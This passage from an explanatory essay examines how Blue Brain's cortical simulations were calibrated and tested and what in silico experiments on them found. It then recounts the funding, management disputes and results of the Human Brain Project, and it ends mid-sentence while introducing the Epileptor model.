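The main test of the whole network was its response to touch. In a living rat, moving a single whisker sends a brief volley of spikes from the thalamus to the cortex, where the layers respond one after another. To imitate this, the team activated 5%, 10% or 15% of the thalamic fibres leading to the central one of the seven columns. They timed the fibres' spikes using recordings from real thalamic neurons, and repeated the stimulus ten times, one second apart.

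They ran this test with 72 combinations of the three settings and the share of active fibres. To pass, each population's response had to begin no more than 10 milliseconds later than in the living animal, fall to half its peak no more than 10 milliseconds later and to a quarter no more than 40 milliseconds later, and not rise a second time. The team left out layer 1, which hardly responded and for which they had no data. Twenty-one combinations passed. They were next to each other in the range of settings, and most had low calcium, low firing rates, few active fibres and a lot of noise.

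The team had adjusted the inputs only to match resting firing rates, so they had not fitted the order and duration of these responses. In most layers the inhibitory neurons responded before the excitatory ones, as they do in the animal. Many of the passing combinations also came close to the measured size of the response relative to the resting rate. The model made some errors, such as a late response from the inhibitory neurons of layer 4. The criteria were also fairly loose, since a response that came too early would have passed. The second reviewer added that the delays probably depend mostly on the distance from the thalamus and the number of synapses on the way. If so, a model could get the delays right with many other details wrong.

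A second test used recordings from awake mice that actively touched an object with their whiskers, and settings in the same range gave the best match. Isbister and colleagues count both whisker experiments as calibration in their overview, but call them validation elsewhere. Both descriptions are partly right, because the responses were a real test of the model but also helped the team choose the settings for all later experiments on the seven columns. Those settings were a calcium level of 1.05 millimolar, a noise ratio of 0.4 and 30% of the recorded firing rates.

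The team then ran the full model with the same injected inputs. It was stable at target rates of 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, but the whole network burst at 30%, the value they had chosen for the seven columns. They took this as a prediction that the real tissue can't sustain higher rates without bursting. However, they had calibrated the injected input to replace all input from outside the seven columns, and the full model already supplies some of that input through its extra connections, which raise the number of internal synapses per neuron by 45% on average. The neurons may therefore have received part of their input twice, which could cause the bursts even if real cortex is stable at these rates.

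### The dispute over activity levels and borrowed data

The first reviewer objected to the claim that a single set of parameters reproduced many experiments. The reviewer wrote that the team had stimulated the model at different levels and that the results depended on the level. Target rates near 100% gave more realistic firing rates in a few cases, whereas targets of 30% and perhaps higher tended to produce synchronised activity that could be called epileptic.

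Isbister and colleagues replied that the target rate represents an unknown error in the recordings, so 100% is not necessarily the most realistic value. The whisker tests worked for rates between 10% and 50%, and other researchers had earlier estimated the true rates at 10% to 30% of the recorded ones. At 30%, the average rate in every layer was just below one spike per second, and most of the activity came from a minority of neurons, as in living cortex. They also noted that the later experiments on the seven columns all used the same settings.

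This answers much of the objection, because the chosen rate agrees with evidence from outside the model. The team cites another study that also found 30%, but that study used the same model, so it adds less support. A more direct test was possible with recordings that the second reviewer recommended, from more than 100 neurons in awake mice. They were made with electrodes attached to single cells, a method that avoids the bias towards active neurons. The team could have compared the model's firing rates with these measured rates without first assuming a correction. They replied that they would take up the suggestion in a future model of the mouse's whisker region.

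The first reviewer also noted that nearly all the recordings of network activity came from the whisker region and one set came from the visual cortex, while the model covers the parts of the touch cortex least related to whiskers. The team agreed that this was a weakness, but said they knew of no similar data for the regions they had modelled and that the whisker region offers simple, well-controlled stimuli. The tests can therefore show that the model behaves like sensory cortex in general, but not that it reproduces the hind-leg region or any other particular part. After the revisions, the reviewer concluded that the limitations mostly remained but that the team acknowledged them much better, and called the work a step forward.

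### What "without parameter tuning" meant in 2015

Markram and colleagues made the bolder claim that simulations of the earlier model reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". They called their approach "zero tweak", meaning that they picked one version of the column and did not modify it to fit the results of any particular experiment on living animals.

Markram and colleagues chose the conditions under which the model ran. With 2 millimolar calcium, the usual level for brain slices in a dish, the model's neurons fired together in slow bursts. At lower levels they fired irregularly and more independently. The pattern changed sharply at between 1.23 and 1.31 millimolar, depending on the version of the column. The researchers ran all their comparisons with living animals close to this transition, often at 1.25 millimolar. They put the level in a living brain at 0.9 to 1.1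 millimolar, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as an animal falls asleep.

The choice of calcium level affected the results. At 1.25 millimolar, groups of three neurons in layer 5 fired in precisely timed sequences, as other researchers had found in living rats. At 1.0, the sequences disappeared. Markram and colleagues took this as a sign that cortex needs to be near the transition to process such signals, but it could also mean that the model matches the data only at an unusual calcium level. The description of the model as a single unchanged version isn't quite accurate either. They say they used a column built from average measurements for all the tests, but the caption for the test of how closely neurons follow the activity of the population names a column based on an individual rat and a calcium level of 1.27.

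The claim is still fair in a narrow sense, because nobody altered individual neurons or synapses to make the network match these recordings. Calcium and the steady voltage apply to the whole network, and it's hard to see how these two settings alone could make different cell types respond to a whisker in roughly the right way. But the phrase could easily mislead a reader into thinking the model had no fitted parameters. The team had searched for channel densities that reproduced recorded spikes, and had doubled or tripled the published synaptic strengths. The 2026 model is better in this respect because its calcium levels lie within the range for living brains and the team explains how its settings affect the results.

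### Many circuits with the same rhythm

Even if a model's activity matched the brain's perfectly, the model might produce it in a different way. The best-known demonstration comes from a much smaller circuit, the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of neurons that drives rhythmic movements of the foregut. In one of these rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder asked how precisely the properties of the neurons and synapses have to be set to produce this rhythm.

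They built a simplified model with one neuron for each group and seven synapses. Each neuron had eight membrane conductances. From a large database they chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third, which gives 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from zero to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the other three any of six, which gives 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations. They simulated all 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000 possible circuits, which took several months on a cluster of computers.

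About a fifth of these circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as its period and the length of each burst, and accepted only circuits for which all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the animals' average. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the original total. They included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The exception was the synapse from the second neuron to the third, which was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This synapse is weak in real animals too, so matching the activity did constrain one part of the mechanism.

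Narrowing the target did little to narrow the range of synapse strengths. Prinz and colleagues picked three of the successful circuits, with a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm, and looked for others that differed from them by less than 10% in every feature. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches, respectively, and most of the synapses in each group still covered the whole range of strengths. Suppose a synapse has a strength of zero in one circuit and 100 nanosiemens in another with the same rhythm. A drug that blocks this synapse would do nothing to the first circuit but could stop the second. A researcher who knew only the normal rhythm could not predict which would happen.

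This result does not establish that real animals differ as much as the successful models do. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues examined that conclusion critically in *Models wagging the dog*, using their own recordings and models. Prinz and colleagues noted that the real circuit also has to work when chemical signals change its neurons and synapses, which would rule out some of the combinations. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) later provided evidence from living cells in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, by connecting real neurons of four types from the same ganglion to one standard model neuron. As their title indicates, the connections in a circuit can make up for differences in how easily its neurons fire. Whether or not real animals contain all these different circuits, the fact that many of them could produce the same activity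 is a problem for anyone who judges a model by its activity.

One way to tell such circuits apart is to disturb them. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* starts from 100 versions of the pyloric model with different parameters but similar output, and tests how well each withstands changes to its parameters. The same approach works for a cortical model if experimenters can make the corresponding change in living tissue.

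Blue Brain had an advantage over Prinz and colleagues, who deliberately left all their synapses free, because it took many of its parameters from measurements and its rule against refitting them excluded many alternatives. But it had to infer most of the wiring, and Isbister and colleagues showed that different wiring can produce the same resting activity. They repeated the calibration on a second version of the seven columns, in which the inhibitory neurons chose their targets as they do in mouse tissue mapped with electron microscopy. With more injected input to the inhibitory neurons, this version also reached the target firing rates. The two versions differed more clearly when the team simulated a whisker flick, which produced a stronger response in the upper layers of the rewired model. Resting firing rates therefore could not have shown which wiring was closer to a real brain's.

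## What experiments on the simulated cortex found

Once the models behaved roughly like living cortex, the researchers ran in silico experiments on them. Some repeated laboratory work, and others would be impossible in an animal. Each result is first a fact about the model. It matters for neuroscience if the same thing happens in living tissue, and it justifies the model's detail only if a simpler model could not have produced it.

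### Calcium and synchronous firing

The calcium level determined whether the neurons of the 2015 column fired together in bursts or more independently. In EPFL's press release *A major proof of concept for brain simulation* (2015), lead author Eilif Muller likens the bursts to the activity of a sleeping brain and the independent firing to that of a waking one.

Nolte, Gal and colleagues (2020) note in *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* that calcium affects excitatory and inhibitory synapses differently. A change in calcium therefore shifts the balance between excitation and inhibition. Above a certain calcium level, activity in one part of the column triggers activity in the rest.

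The simulation supports the claim that calcium could switch the circuit from one state to the other. EPFL made a stronger claim, presenting the result as the discovery that calcium has a fundamental role in controlling brain states. According to the same press release, many other cellular and synaptic mechanisms can also switch the state. In the 2026 model, reducing noise in the injected input had much the same effect as raising calcium. Nolte and colleagues call the synchronous state at high calcium "nonbiological", which fits badly with the comparison to sleep. To test calcium's role in an animal, experimenters would have to change the calcium around the cortex while holding the other influences steady.

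Networks of point neurons also switch between independent and synchronous firing when the balance of excitation and inhibition changes, so the switch doesn't require a detailed model. Blue Brain tied it to a calcium concentration that experimenters can measure, but a modeller could add the same calcium rule to the synapses of point neurons.

The 2015 team also looked for two kinds of neuron that other researchers had recently discovered in living brains: "choristers", which fire in time with their neighbours, and "soloists", which don't. The column contained both, even though nobody had built it to produce them. This is good evidence for the model, and the team could then propose which cell types and synapses are responsible.

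### Cliques of neurons

*Cliques of Neurons Bound into Cavities Provide a Missing Link* (Reimann, Nolte and colleagues, 2017) searched the column's wiring for cliques, groups of neurons in which every pair is connected. It counted only directed cliques, in which the neurons can be ordered so that each sends signals to all those after it and the last only receives. Four neurons form six pairs, so if each pair has a connection in just one direction, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns. Of these, 24 are directed cliques, one for each way of ordering four neurons, and the other 40 contain a loop.

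A short calculation shows how rare large cliques would be if the wiring were random. In a network of N neurons where each possible connection exists with probability p, the expected number of directed cliques of n neurons is about

Nⁿ · p^(n(n−1)/2)

The Blue Brain column has about 31,000 neurons and a connection probability of about 0.8%. If its connections were random, it would have some 15 million cliques of three neurons, 240,000 of four, 30 of five and practically none of six. It actually has cliques of seven or eight neurons, and as many as 80 million cliques of a single size. That size is four neurons according to the 2017 paper and three according to Nolte and colleagues.

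The team compared the column with three control networks. One had purely random connections. The second kept the neurons' three-dimensional shapes but connected them by a random rule. The third kept the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a neuron of another at a given distance. All three had far fewer cliques than the column, and the difference was greater for larger cliques. The large cliques therefore depend on the shapes of individual neurons and where their branches meet, although the team could not say exactly how.

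They then stimulated the column with nine patterns of input from the thalamus, 30 times each, and measured the correlation between the firing of connected neurons. Pairs that belonged to many large cliques were more strongly correlated. Within a clique, the correlation was highest between the last two neurons, which share the most inputs. The first and last neurons were no more correlated than the first and second, even though a signal can take many indirect routes from the first to the last. So the correlations seem to come more from shared input than from signals passed along the clique.

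The paper also describes cavities, the holes that appear when cliques share neurons without merging into a larger clique. After a stimulus, the connections in use formed more and more complex cavities, which collapsed within about a tenth of a second. Reimann and colleagues conjectured that cliques might represent features of a stimulus and cavities the associations between them. The simulated column has no task to perform, so the simulation can't test this conjecture or show whether the column uses cavities for anything.

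Members of the team also looked for cliques in slices of real cortex, recording from up to 12 neurons at a time. In 55 experiments they found many cliques of up to four neurons and one of five. When they imitated the procedure in the model, they found fewer. This confirms that small cliques are common in living tissue and suggests that the model contains too few of them. The largest cliques and their effect on firing are much harder to check, because researchers would have to record from many more connected neurons at once.

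Nolte and colleagues asked how much this fine structure matters for the column's activity. They kept every neuron and synapse in place but changed which excitatory neurons the synapses came from, choosing the new source neurons based on the average shape of each cell type. The number of connections between any two types stayed almost the same, but the number of three-neuron cliques fell from around 80 million to just over 60 million, and no neuron was as highly connected as the most connected ones had been.

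The two versions had "superficially very similar" activity, including similar average firing rates. But the rewired column responded less consistently when the same stimulus was repeated, and it switched to synchronous firing at a lower calcium level. In the largest cliques, the last two neurons were no longer more correlated than the first two. Nolte and colleagues say they can't attribute all these differences to the cliques, because the rewiring also evened out how many connections each neuron has.

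Anyone interested in average firing rates could therefore have used simpler wiring, and counting cliques requires no simulation at all. Studying the correlations requires the detailed wiring but perhaps not the detailed neurons. Nolte and colleagues cite earlier work in which small patterns of connections shaped the correlations in simpler networks of spiking neurons.

### Cell assemblies

A cell assembly is a group of neurons that repeatedly fire together. Donald Hebb introduced the idea in 1949, and neuroscientists often sum it up as "cells that fire together, wire together". In *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024) studied the reverse relationship, how the wiring determines which cells fire together. This is hard to study experimentally because researchers can record thousands of neurons at once but usually can't see how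 they are connected.

The team presented ten patterns of thalamic input, 25 times each, to a model of about 212,000 neurons. They divided the activity into 20-millisecond steps, kept the steps with unusually high firing rates and grouped those in which similar sets of neurons were active, which gave 11 assemblies. Each stimulus activated two or three assemblies, one after the other, over about 110 milliseconds. On average, an assembly contained 7% of the excitatory neurons, and 40% of all excitatory neurons belonged to no assembly.

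Next they tested how well different features of the wiring predicted membership. Let H(A) be the uncertainty about whether a given neuron belongs to assembly A, and H(A|X) the uncertainty that remains once feature X is known. The share of the uncertainty that X removes is

(H(A) − H(A|X)) / H(A)

The measure is 0 if a feature doesn't help predict whether a neuron belongs to an assembly and 1 if it settles the question. Knowing a neuron's direct input from the thalamus removed up to 30% of the uncertainty, and knowing its connections from other members of the assembly removed up to 22%. Input from the thalamus mattered most for the assemblies that fired early, and connections within the cortex mattered most for the one that fired last. Knowing whether the synapses from an assembly sat close together on a neuron's dendrites removed up to 10%. These three shares overlap, so they can't be added.

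Ecker and colleagues knew every connection and every input in the model, yet they could only partly explain why a neuron joined one assembly and not another. Even the best single feature left at least 70% of the uncertainty. They were not surprised, since it is notoriously hard to work out the activity of such a network from its structure.

The result on dendrites is the strongest case for a detailed model. The team picked the ten neurons in each assembly for which the clustering of synapses seemed to matter most, and replayed their inputs under altered conditions. Removing the voltage-dependent channels from the dendrites caused 45% of these neurons to drop out of their assembly. Blocking NMDA receptors, a kind of channel that opens fully only if the local voltage is already raised, caused 36% to drop out. Typical neurons would probably be less affected. But a point-neuron model could not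 have shown the effect, because its neurons have no dendrites on which synapses could cluster.

Experimenters have seen assemblies in living animals, mostly in the upper layers that their microscopes can reach. When Ecker and colleagues analyzed only layers 2 and 3 of the simulated cortex, they found assemblies that largely matched the upper parts of the early assemblies. The researchers predict that the assemblies seen in animals also extend into the deeper layers, and that experimenters may be missing the late assemblies entirely. Recordings from all layers at once could test this.

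### Silencing and exciting chosen cells

In optogenetics, experimenters give a chosen type of neuron a light-sensitive protein so they can silence or excite it with light. Isbister and colleagues imitated the light by injecting current into the simulated cell bodies, with less current for deeper cells because tissue absorbs and scatters light. They repeated three published experiments and then tried manipulations the original researchers could not perform.

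The first experiment, by Varani and colleagues, examined the route a touch signal takes through the cortex. In the textbook account, the signal arrives from the thalamus in layer 4 and then travels up to layers 2 and 3. When they silenced the excitatory neurons of layer 4 in mice while holding a whisker to one side, the voltage response in layers 2 and 3 shrank. The same happened in the model. The modelers had adjusted the strength of the simulated light used for silencing to match its effect on layer 4, but they had not fitted the response in the layers above.

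Silencing layer 4 has several effects at once, because its neurons excite both the excitatory neurons of layers 2 and 3 and inhibitory neurons that influence them. The model let the team keep layer 4 active and cut only its direct connections to those excitatory neurons. The response shrank almost as much as when layer 4 was silenced. The team concluded that layer 4 strengthens the response directly rather than through inhibitory neurons.

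They then cut the connections from other layers in the same way. Connections among the neurons of layers 2 and 3 mattered about as much as those from layer 4. Connections from layer 5 mattered much less, and those from layer 6 hardly mattered at all.

This result helps explain the experiment as well as reproduce it, but the explanation depends on how accurately the model reproduces the strength of each connection. Several indirect effects could also have cancelled each other out. Experimenters can't yet selectively cut these connections in an animal, though Isbister and colleagues expect that new strains of mice may soon let them silence layer 5 and test that part of the prediction. A layered network of point neurons would have allowed the same cuts if its connections were equally well measured.

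The second experiment was based on one in the visual cortex, in which Shapiro and colleagues showed mice striped patterns of varying contrast while exciting PV neurons, a common type of inhibitory neuron. The Blue Brain team fed similar patterns into a single simulated column of touch cortex. They first ran 45 simulations to find input settings that gave suitable responses, so the basic responses to contrast were partly fitted. Exciting the PV neurons weakened the excitatory neurons' responses to contrast, as it had in the mice. But none of the model's Sst neurons, another inhibitory type, responded reliably to contrast, whereas Shapiro and colleagues had found some that did.

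At high contrast, the PV neurons in layer 6 of the model fired less the more the team excited them. Mahrach and colleagues had already reported this paradoxical effect in living mice, and the team looked for it only after a reviewer suggested it. So although the paper lists the effect among its predictions, it is mostly a successful check on the model. The match isn't exact, since the mice showed the effect at rest and the model showed it only during strong stimulation. Theorists can also reproduce the effect with just one excitatory and one inhibitory population. Exciting the inhibitory neurons quiets the excitatory neurons that normally drive them, and losing that drive can outweigh the direct excitation.

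The third experiment tested how well inhibitory neurons pick up a signal from excitatory ones. In slices of mouse cortex, Prince and colleagues had stimulated ten excitatory cells, and the firing of nearby inhibitory neurons reflected the signal. In the model, under conditions closer to a living brain, ten cells had hardly any effect, and the signal became clearer as the team increased the number towards 1,000. The difference is plausible because the living brain has less reliable synapses and more background activity, but almost any model with these two features would predict that more cells are needed. The exact numbers are harder to compare, since the team also made the stimulated cells fire faster than Prince and colleagues had.

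### Moving the inhibitory synapses

In the rewired version of the seven columns, inhibitory neurons connected to other neurons in the patterns seen in mouse tissue. PV neurons now formed synapses on or near the cell bodies of their targets, and a type called VIP mostly inhibited other inhibitory neurons. As a result, excitatory neurons received fewer inhibitory synapses.

Most of them still needed about the same injected input to reach their target firing rates. Isbister and colleagues attribute this to the new position of the PV synapses, because inhibition close to the cell body has more influence on whether a neuron fires. But they had also readjusted the synapses to keep the responses between pairs of neurons at their measured size. For PV neurons, this meant on average 2.4 times as many transmitter packets ready for release. Some of the stronger inhibition may come from this change rather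 than from the position.

Responses to a simulated whisker flick also differed. They peaked later in every layer and were slightly weaker in layers 5 and 6. Two groups of inhibitory neurons were strongly inhibited towards the end of the response, and around the same time the excitatory neurons of layers 5 and 6 became more active. The team suggests that this inhibition caused the increased activity, but did not test this by blocking the inhibition.

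Electron microscopy supports the new wiring, at least in the mouse, but it can't show whether the wiring affects activity as predicted. Testing that directly would require rewiring the inhibitory neurons of a living animal and comparing the two circuits, which nobody can do. A point-neuron model could include the new choice of target cells, but it could distinguish a synapse near the cell body from one far out on a dendrite only by giving them different strengths.

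### A test for electrodes

A simulation can be useful because researchers know everything that happened in it, even if they can't explain it. An electrode placed between neurons picks up spikes from many of them at once. Software then uses each spike's shape to assign it to a neuron, a process called spike sorting. Researchers can't check the result in a living brain because they don't know which neuron produced each spike, but in a simulation they can compare it with the computer's record of every spike.

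Laquitaine and colleagues used the 2026 model for such a test, which Isbister and colleagues summarise. They placed virtual electrodes in the simulated tissue, calculated the signals these would pick up, and ran ordinary spike-sorting software on them. The distribution of sorted firing rates was very similar to that found in living animals with the same type of electrode and software. The researchers estimated from this that true firing rates are about 30% of recorded ones.

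The simulation was already running at that level, but the test could still have failed. If spike sorting had only doubled the apparent firing rates, the rates in the simulated recordings would have been well below those in the real ones. The agreement shows that the assumed rates and the measured distortion are consistent with each other.

The model has to meet fewer requirements for this use than it would to explain cortex. Its electrical signals and mix of active and quiet neurons have to be realistic, but its circuit doesn't have to process touch correctly. Detail is valuable here because the signal outside a neuron depends on the neuron's shape and on where current enters and leaves it, which point neurons alone don't represent.

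### Complexity and insight

Some neuroscientists doubted from the start that so much detail would be useful. In Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, Chris Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, said of the 2015 simulated column that "the complexity of the model far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured". He had an interest in the matter, since he leads the group behind Spaun, a brain model with 2.5 million much simpler neurons. Markram replied that the column was a first, imperfect draft that would improve as experiments supplied more detail. That reply would answer a complaint about accuracy, but Eliasmith's complaint was that the model captured too little for its complexity. Adding detail makes that problem worse unless it also leads to more findings.

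The journal eLife made a similar point in its editorial assessment of the 2026 model, calling the results solid but adding that a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced them. The paper supports this, since its optogenetic experiments used at most seven columns, about 5% of the 4.2 million neurons. The researchers replied that they had to get the columns right first, and that nobody had known beforehand whether the full model would settle into stable activity.

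The full model produced a result that a few columns could not. When the team stimulated the forelimb region, activity also appeared in distant regions after delays of 60 to 100 milliseconds. In the most active of these regions, the response stayed within layer 6. A reviewer asked whether this matches living brains. The team knew of no data that would confirm it, so this result is among the hardest to check.

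Another reviewer asked what the work teaches conceptually, especially about the whole region it covers. The simulated animal wasn't doing or perceiving anything specific, so the reviewer found it hard to connect the results to larger questions, such as whether the cortex works by predicting its own input. Isbister and colleagues answered that their main goal was to publish a well-tested model as an open resource for more detailed studies. They listed seven studies that had already used it, on topics such as the origin of EEG signals and how synapses change with experience.

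A shared tool can be worth building even if its builders discover little with it, but its value then depends on what others do with it. At least five of the seven studies have a first author who also worked on the 2026 paper, and the team describes the spike-sorting study as its own work too. The answer also does not settle the reviewer's question. The clearest explanation in the paper is that layer 4 drives the layers above it directly, and the team found this by simulating seven columns and cutting one set of connections at a time.

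## What the two projects promised and what they delivered

In his 2009 TED talk, Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, but nobody has built one. The column that Blue Brain published in 2015 has about one neuron for every three million in a human brain, and the 2026 model has about one for every 21,000. Both projects also had more modest aims and achieved some of them. Whether the shortfall counts against brain simulation depends on what caused it, and several of the causes had little to do with science.

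### From a human brain to a mouse brain

Blue Brain later set a nearer target, a model of the whole mouse brain by 2024, but missed that too. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 17 times as many as the 2026 model. The project released a mouse brain atlas that estimates the number and location of each type of cell in every region. Modellers can start from the atlas but can't run it as a simulation, because it lacks the cells' branches, synapses and ion channels.

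Blue Brain's method made the target hard to reach. The 2026 model needed hardly any new neuron shapes, because all eight of its regions are cortex and could share the same stock of cells. The cerebellum and brainstem contain quite different neurons, so each region would have required its own round of recording, tracing and fitting, which was the slow part of the work.

Frégnac argued in 2021 that a ten-year deadline suited the people who set it. People at funding agencies could hope to see the result in their lifetime, and if the task took longer, the founders could blame a lack of money or co-operation. He also acknowledged that there may have been a better reason, the hope that new technology would arrive during the project.

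The Swiss government paid for most of Blue Brain through EPFL, separately from the European money for the Human Brain Project. Frégnac put the two projects' combined funding at more than a billion euros. He was probably counting the full billion the Human Brain Project had expected, but it received about 60% of that.

Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. In 2025, Markram and former colleagues launched the Open Brain Institute, a non-profit that gives researchers online access to the project's models and software. The institute is the obvious candidate to make the improvements the team had promised its reviewers. It may also show how much demand there is for the models among scientists who didn't help build them.

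### How the Human Brain Project won its funding

The Human Brain Project started as one of six proposals in a European contest for "flagships", research programmes that were to receive about €100 million a year for ten years. Frégnac recounts in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that two proposals won, the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick.

Frégnac, who took part in the Human Brain Project's early phase, says most participants were convinced from the start that nobody would simulate a complete human brain in ten years. The promise may still have helped the project get funding. The Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary doubts that the project would have won the money "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal", as quoted in Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a history of the project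 that first appeared in *Nature* in 2023.

According to Frégnac, the contract that Markram and EPFL agreed with the European Commission in 2012, before the work began, was quite different from the proposal that had won the contest. It put more weight on databases and supercomputers and less on basic neuroscience. Restrictions on experiments with monkeys and other primates soon followed, although their brains are the most similar to ours.

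Some members of the Human Brain Project deny that it ever promised a simulated brain. *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* (Destexhe, 2021) responds to a documentary by Noah Hutton, who had followed Markram for about ten years. Destexhe, a founding member of the project, complained that the media and many critics had mistaken Blue Brain's goal for that of the whole European project. By his estimate, the detailed simulation of a human brain made up perhaps 10% of the plan, in money and effort. Most of the rest went to simpler models, atlases, databases, robotics and brain-inspired computer chips. Many of the people doing this work had collaborated in earlier European projects, where they tried to extract principles from experiments, turn them into equations and build them into circuits.

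Jirsa (2021) made the same complaint about the film in *Say What Was Not Said*. He led one of the project's three scientific work packages and said nobody had asked him for an interview.

The division of the budget supports them, but Markram contributed to the confusion along with careless readers. According to Scientific American, he said that the Human Brain Project would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the cellular level within a decade. He was the project's director, so taxpayers could reasonably believe him. Destexhe also suspected that critics who ignored the other 90% were acting out of ego or a personal conflict with Markram. That suspicion can't apply to Frégnac's later criticism, which is largely about that 90%.

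### The removal of cognitive neuroscience

Markram, Karlheinz Meier and Richard Frackowiak directed the project at first. In March 2014, five months after it started, they decided to remove Stanislas Dehaene's cognition division. Destexhe, who hosted the meeting in Paris where the vote took place, says that most of the project's neuroscientists supported the division, that the directors forced the decision through against nearly half the project, and that their reasons are still unclear. Markram told Scientific American that there had been a dispute over how to divide the money. A network of 18 laboratories left the project.

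This decision affected the science as well as morale. Markram had hoped a model would show how circuits give rise to cognition. To test whether one does, researchers need good measurements of what people and animals perceive, remember and decide, and the departing laboratories specialised in making them.

In July 2014, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the European Commission, and several hundred eventually signed. They complained of poor management, wrote that the project had partly strayed from its scientific course, and asked for an independent review. The project's board responded with a mediation, and a committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project published its report in March 2015. According to Pipa and colleagues, the committee recommended that the project set fewer and more achievable goals, bring back cognitive neuroscience, open part of its budget to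 outside groups, and describe its aims clearly and faithfully.

The board had already voted in February 2015 to replace the three directors with a larger body. The scientific leadership moved from EPFL to Research Centre Jülich in Germany, where Katrin Amunts became scientific research director. The project also separated from Blue Brain in practice, as the EU had requested.

Cognitive research returned through an open competition, but Pipa and colleagues think the upheaval had harmed it. Its early findings rarely went beyond what was already known and had little connection to the brain models. Later work focused on a few functions, such as coordinating vision and movement, and Pipa and colleagues found it much better integrated.

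### From single cells to whole regions

The project still planned to simulate the human brain, but it switched from simulating each cell to using mean-field models. Destexhe attributes the switch to the available data. Brain scanners and scalp electrodes measure the combined activity of many neurons, so simulating each cell doesn't help a modeller reproduce these signals. Some whole-brain mean-field models run on a laptop.

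One model simulates a brain under anaesthesia. Researchers change how its synaptic receptors respond, as an anaesthetic would, and observe the effect on activity across the whole brain. Pipa and colleagues report that researchers comparing mouse, monkey and human brains found different degrees of synchrony, which they attributed to the longer time signals take to cross a larger brain. In another model, researchers weaken the connections between the hemispheres to imitate ageing and study why mental abilities decline faster in some healthy people than in others.

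Frégnac accepts that such models can produce useful predictions, but he distrusts the averaging. Mean-field equations treat the differences between neurons as random variation around an average. He thinks these differences carry information, so the average may leave out part of what causes the brain's behaviour. He also believes that the turn to large scales came from the change in leadership rather than from a new understanding of the brain. Destexhe's argument about data answers only part of this criticism, because it justifies mean-field models for brain scans but doesn't explain how the cells produce the activity that the scanners measure.

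Near the end of the project, its members wrote a joint paper, which Frégnac quotes. They distinguished a digital twin, a model built for a particular purpose, from a full replica that represents every aspect of the brain at every level. They wrote that such a replica is "neither achievable nor does it seem of clear practical use".

The second half of that statement is more surprising, because better data and faster computers might one day make a replica achievable but would not make it useful. The statement is also narrower than it sounds. Blue Brain's models were never full replicas in this sense, and someone could agree with the statement and still think that detailed models of the cortex are worth building. Frégnac welcomed the clarification but expected the public to remember the word "twin".

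### Atlases, chips and EBRAINS

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having received €607 million of the promised billion. According to the breakdown in Scientific American, €406 million of this came from the EU, though Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding. About 500 scientists at 155 institutions took part, and they produced more than 3,000 publications and 12 spin-off companies.

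The best-known result is an atlas of the human brain. Researchers cut brains from deceased donors into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, photographed the slices and reassembled them in three dimensions. They then drew borders where the arrangement of cells changes. Because these borders differ from person to person, the atlas combines several brains and maps the probability that a given spot belongs to a given area. It contains more than 200 of these maps, and researchers used it to identify six areas at the front of the brain that nobody had described before.

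The project also produced an algorithm that builds the layout of a brain region from microscope images. Researchers used it to map CA1, a part of the hippocampus that is important for memory. The map has about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, more of both than Blue Brain's 2026 model. Neuron counts are a poor measure of progress partly because a layout shows where the cells are and how they may connect, but lacks the electrical behaviour that a working model needs.

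Two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker in Manchester and BrainScaleS in Heidelberg, existed before the Human Brain Project. Pipa and colleagues credit the project with the software that made them available to outside researchers and with support for a second generation of both. A company in Dresden now sells the newer SpiNNaker.

Most of these results are available on EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find data, atlases and models and run simulations on supercomputers. At the end of the project, EBRAINS had about 8,500 returning users from nearly 1,500 institutions, and by 2024 it offered more than 1,000 datasets and 250 models. Pipa and colleagues found that use of its Medical Informatics Platform, which lets researchers analyse patient data without moving them out of the hospital, had remained limited. Frégnac asked what share of Europe's neuroscience data had actually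 reached the databases.

EBRAINS almost lost its funding in March 2023, when the European Commission turned down an application for €38 million. The Commission reopened the competition in June after talks with the project, and in January 2024 it granted the money, which was to last until 2026. EBRAINS therefore remains in service and free to use, but will soon need other funding. Pipa and colleagues expect its place on the EU's list of priority research infrastructures to secure it in the long run.

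### A model of one patient's seizures

The project's most advanced medical result is the Virtual Epileptic Patient, a model that surgeons may one day use to plan operations. About a third of people with epilepsy don't respond to drugs. Surgeons can help some of them by removing the part of the brain where the seizures start, but they first have to find it, and many patients still have seizures afterward.

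Jirsa and colleagues in Marseille build a separate model for every patient. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a review article, describes the steps:

1. An ordinary MRI scan shows the patient's anatomy, and software divides the brain into regions.
2. A second kind of scan follows the movement of water along nerve fibres, from which the software estimates how strongly the regions are connected.
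3. Each region receives a small set of equations called the Epileptor, which can switch between normal activity and a seizure.
4. Doctors record real seizures with electrodes inside the patient's brain.
5. A statistical method searches for the parameter values that best account for these recordings, and so estimates which regions start the seizures.
6. Researchers can then remove a region from the model and run it again, to see whether the seizures stop.

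A reduced form of the Epileptor has just two quantities for each region i:

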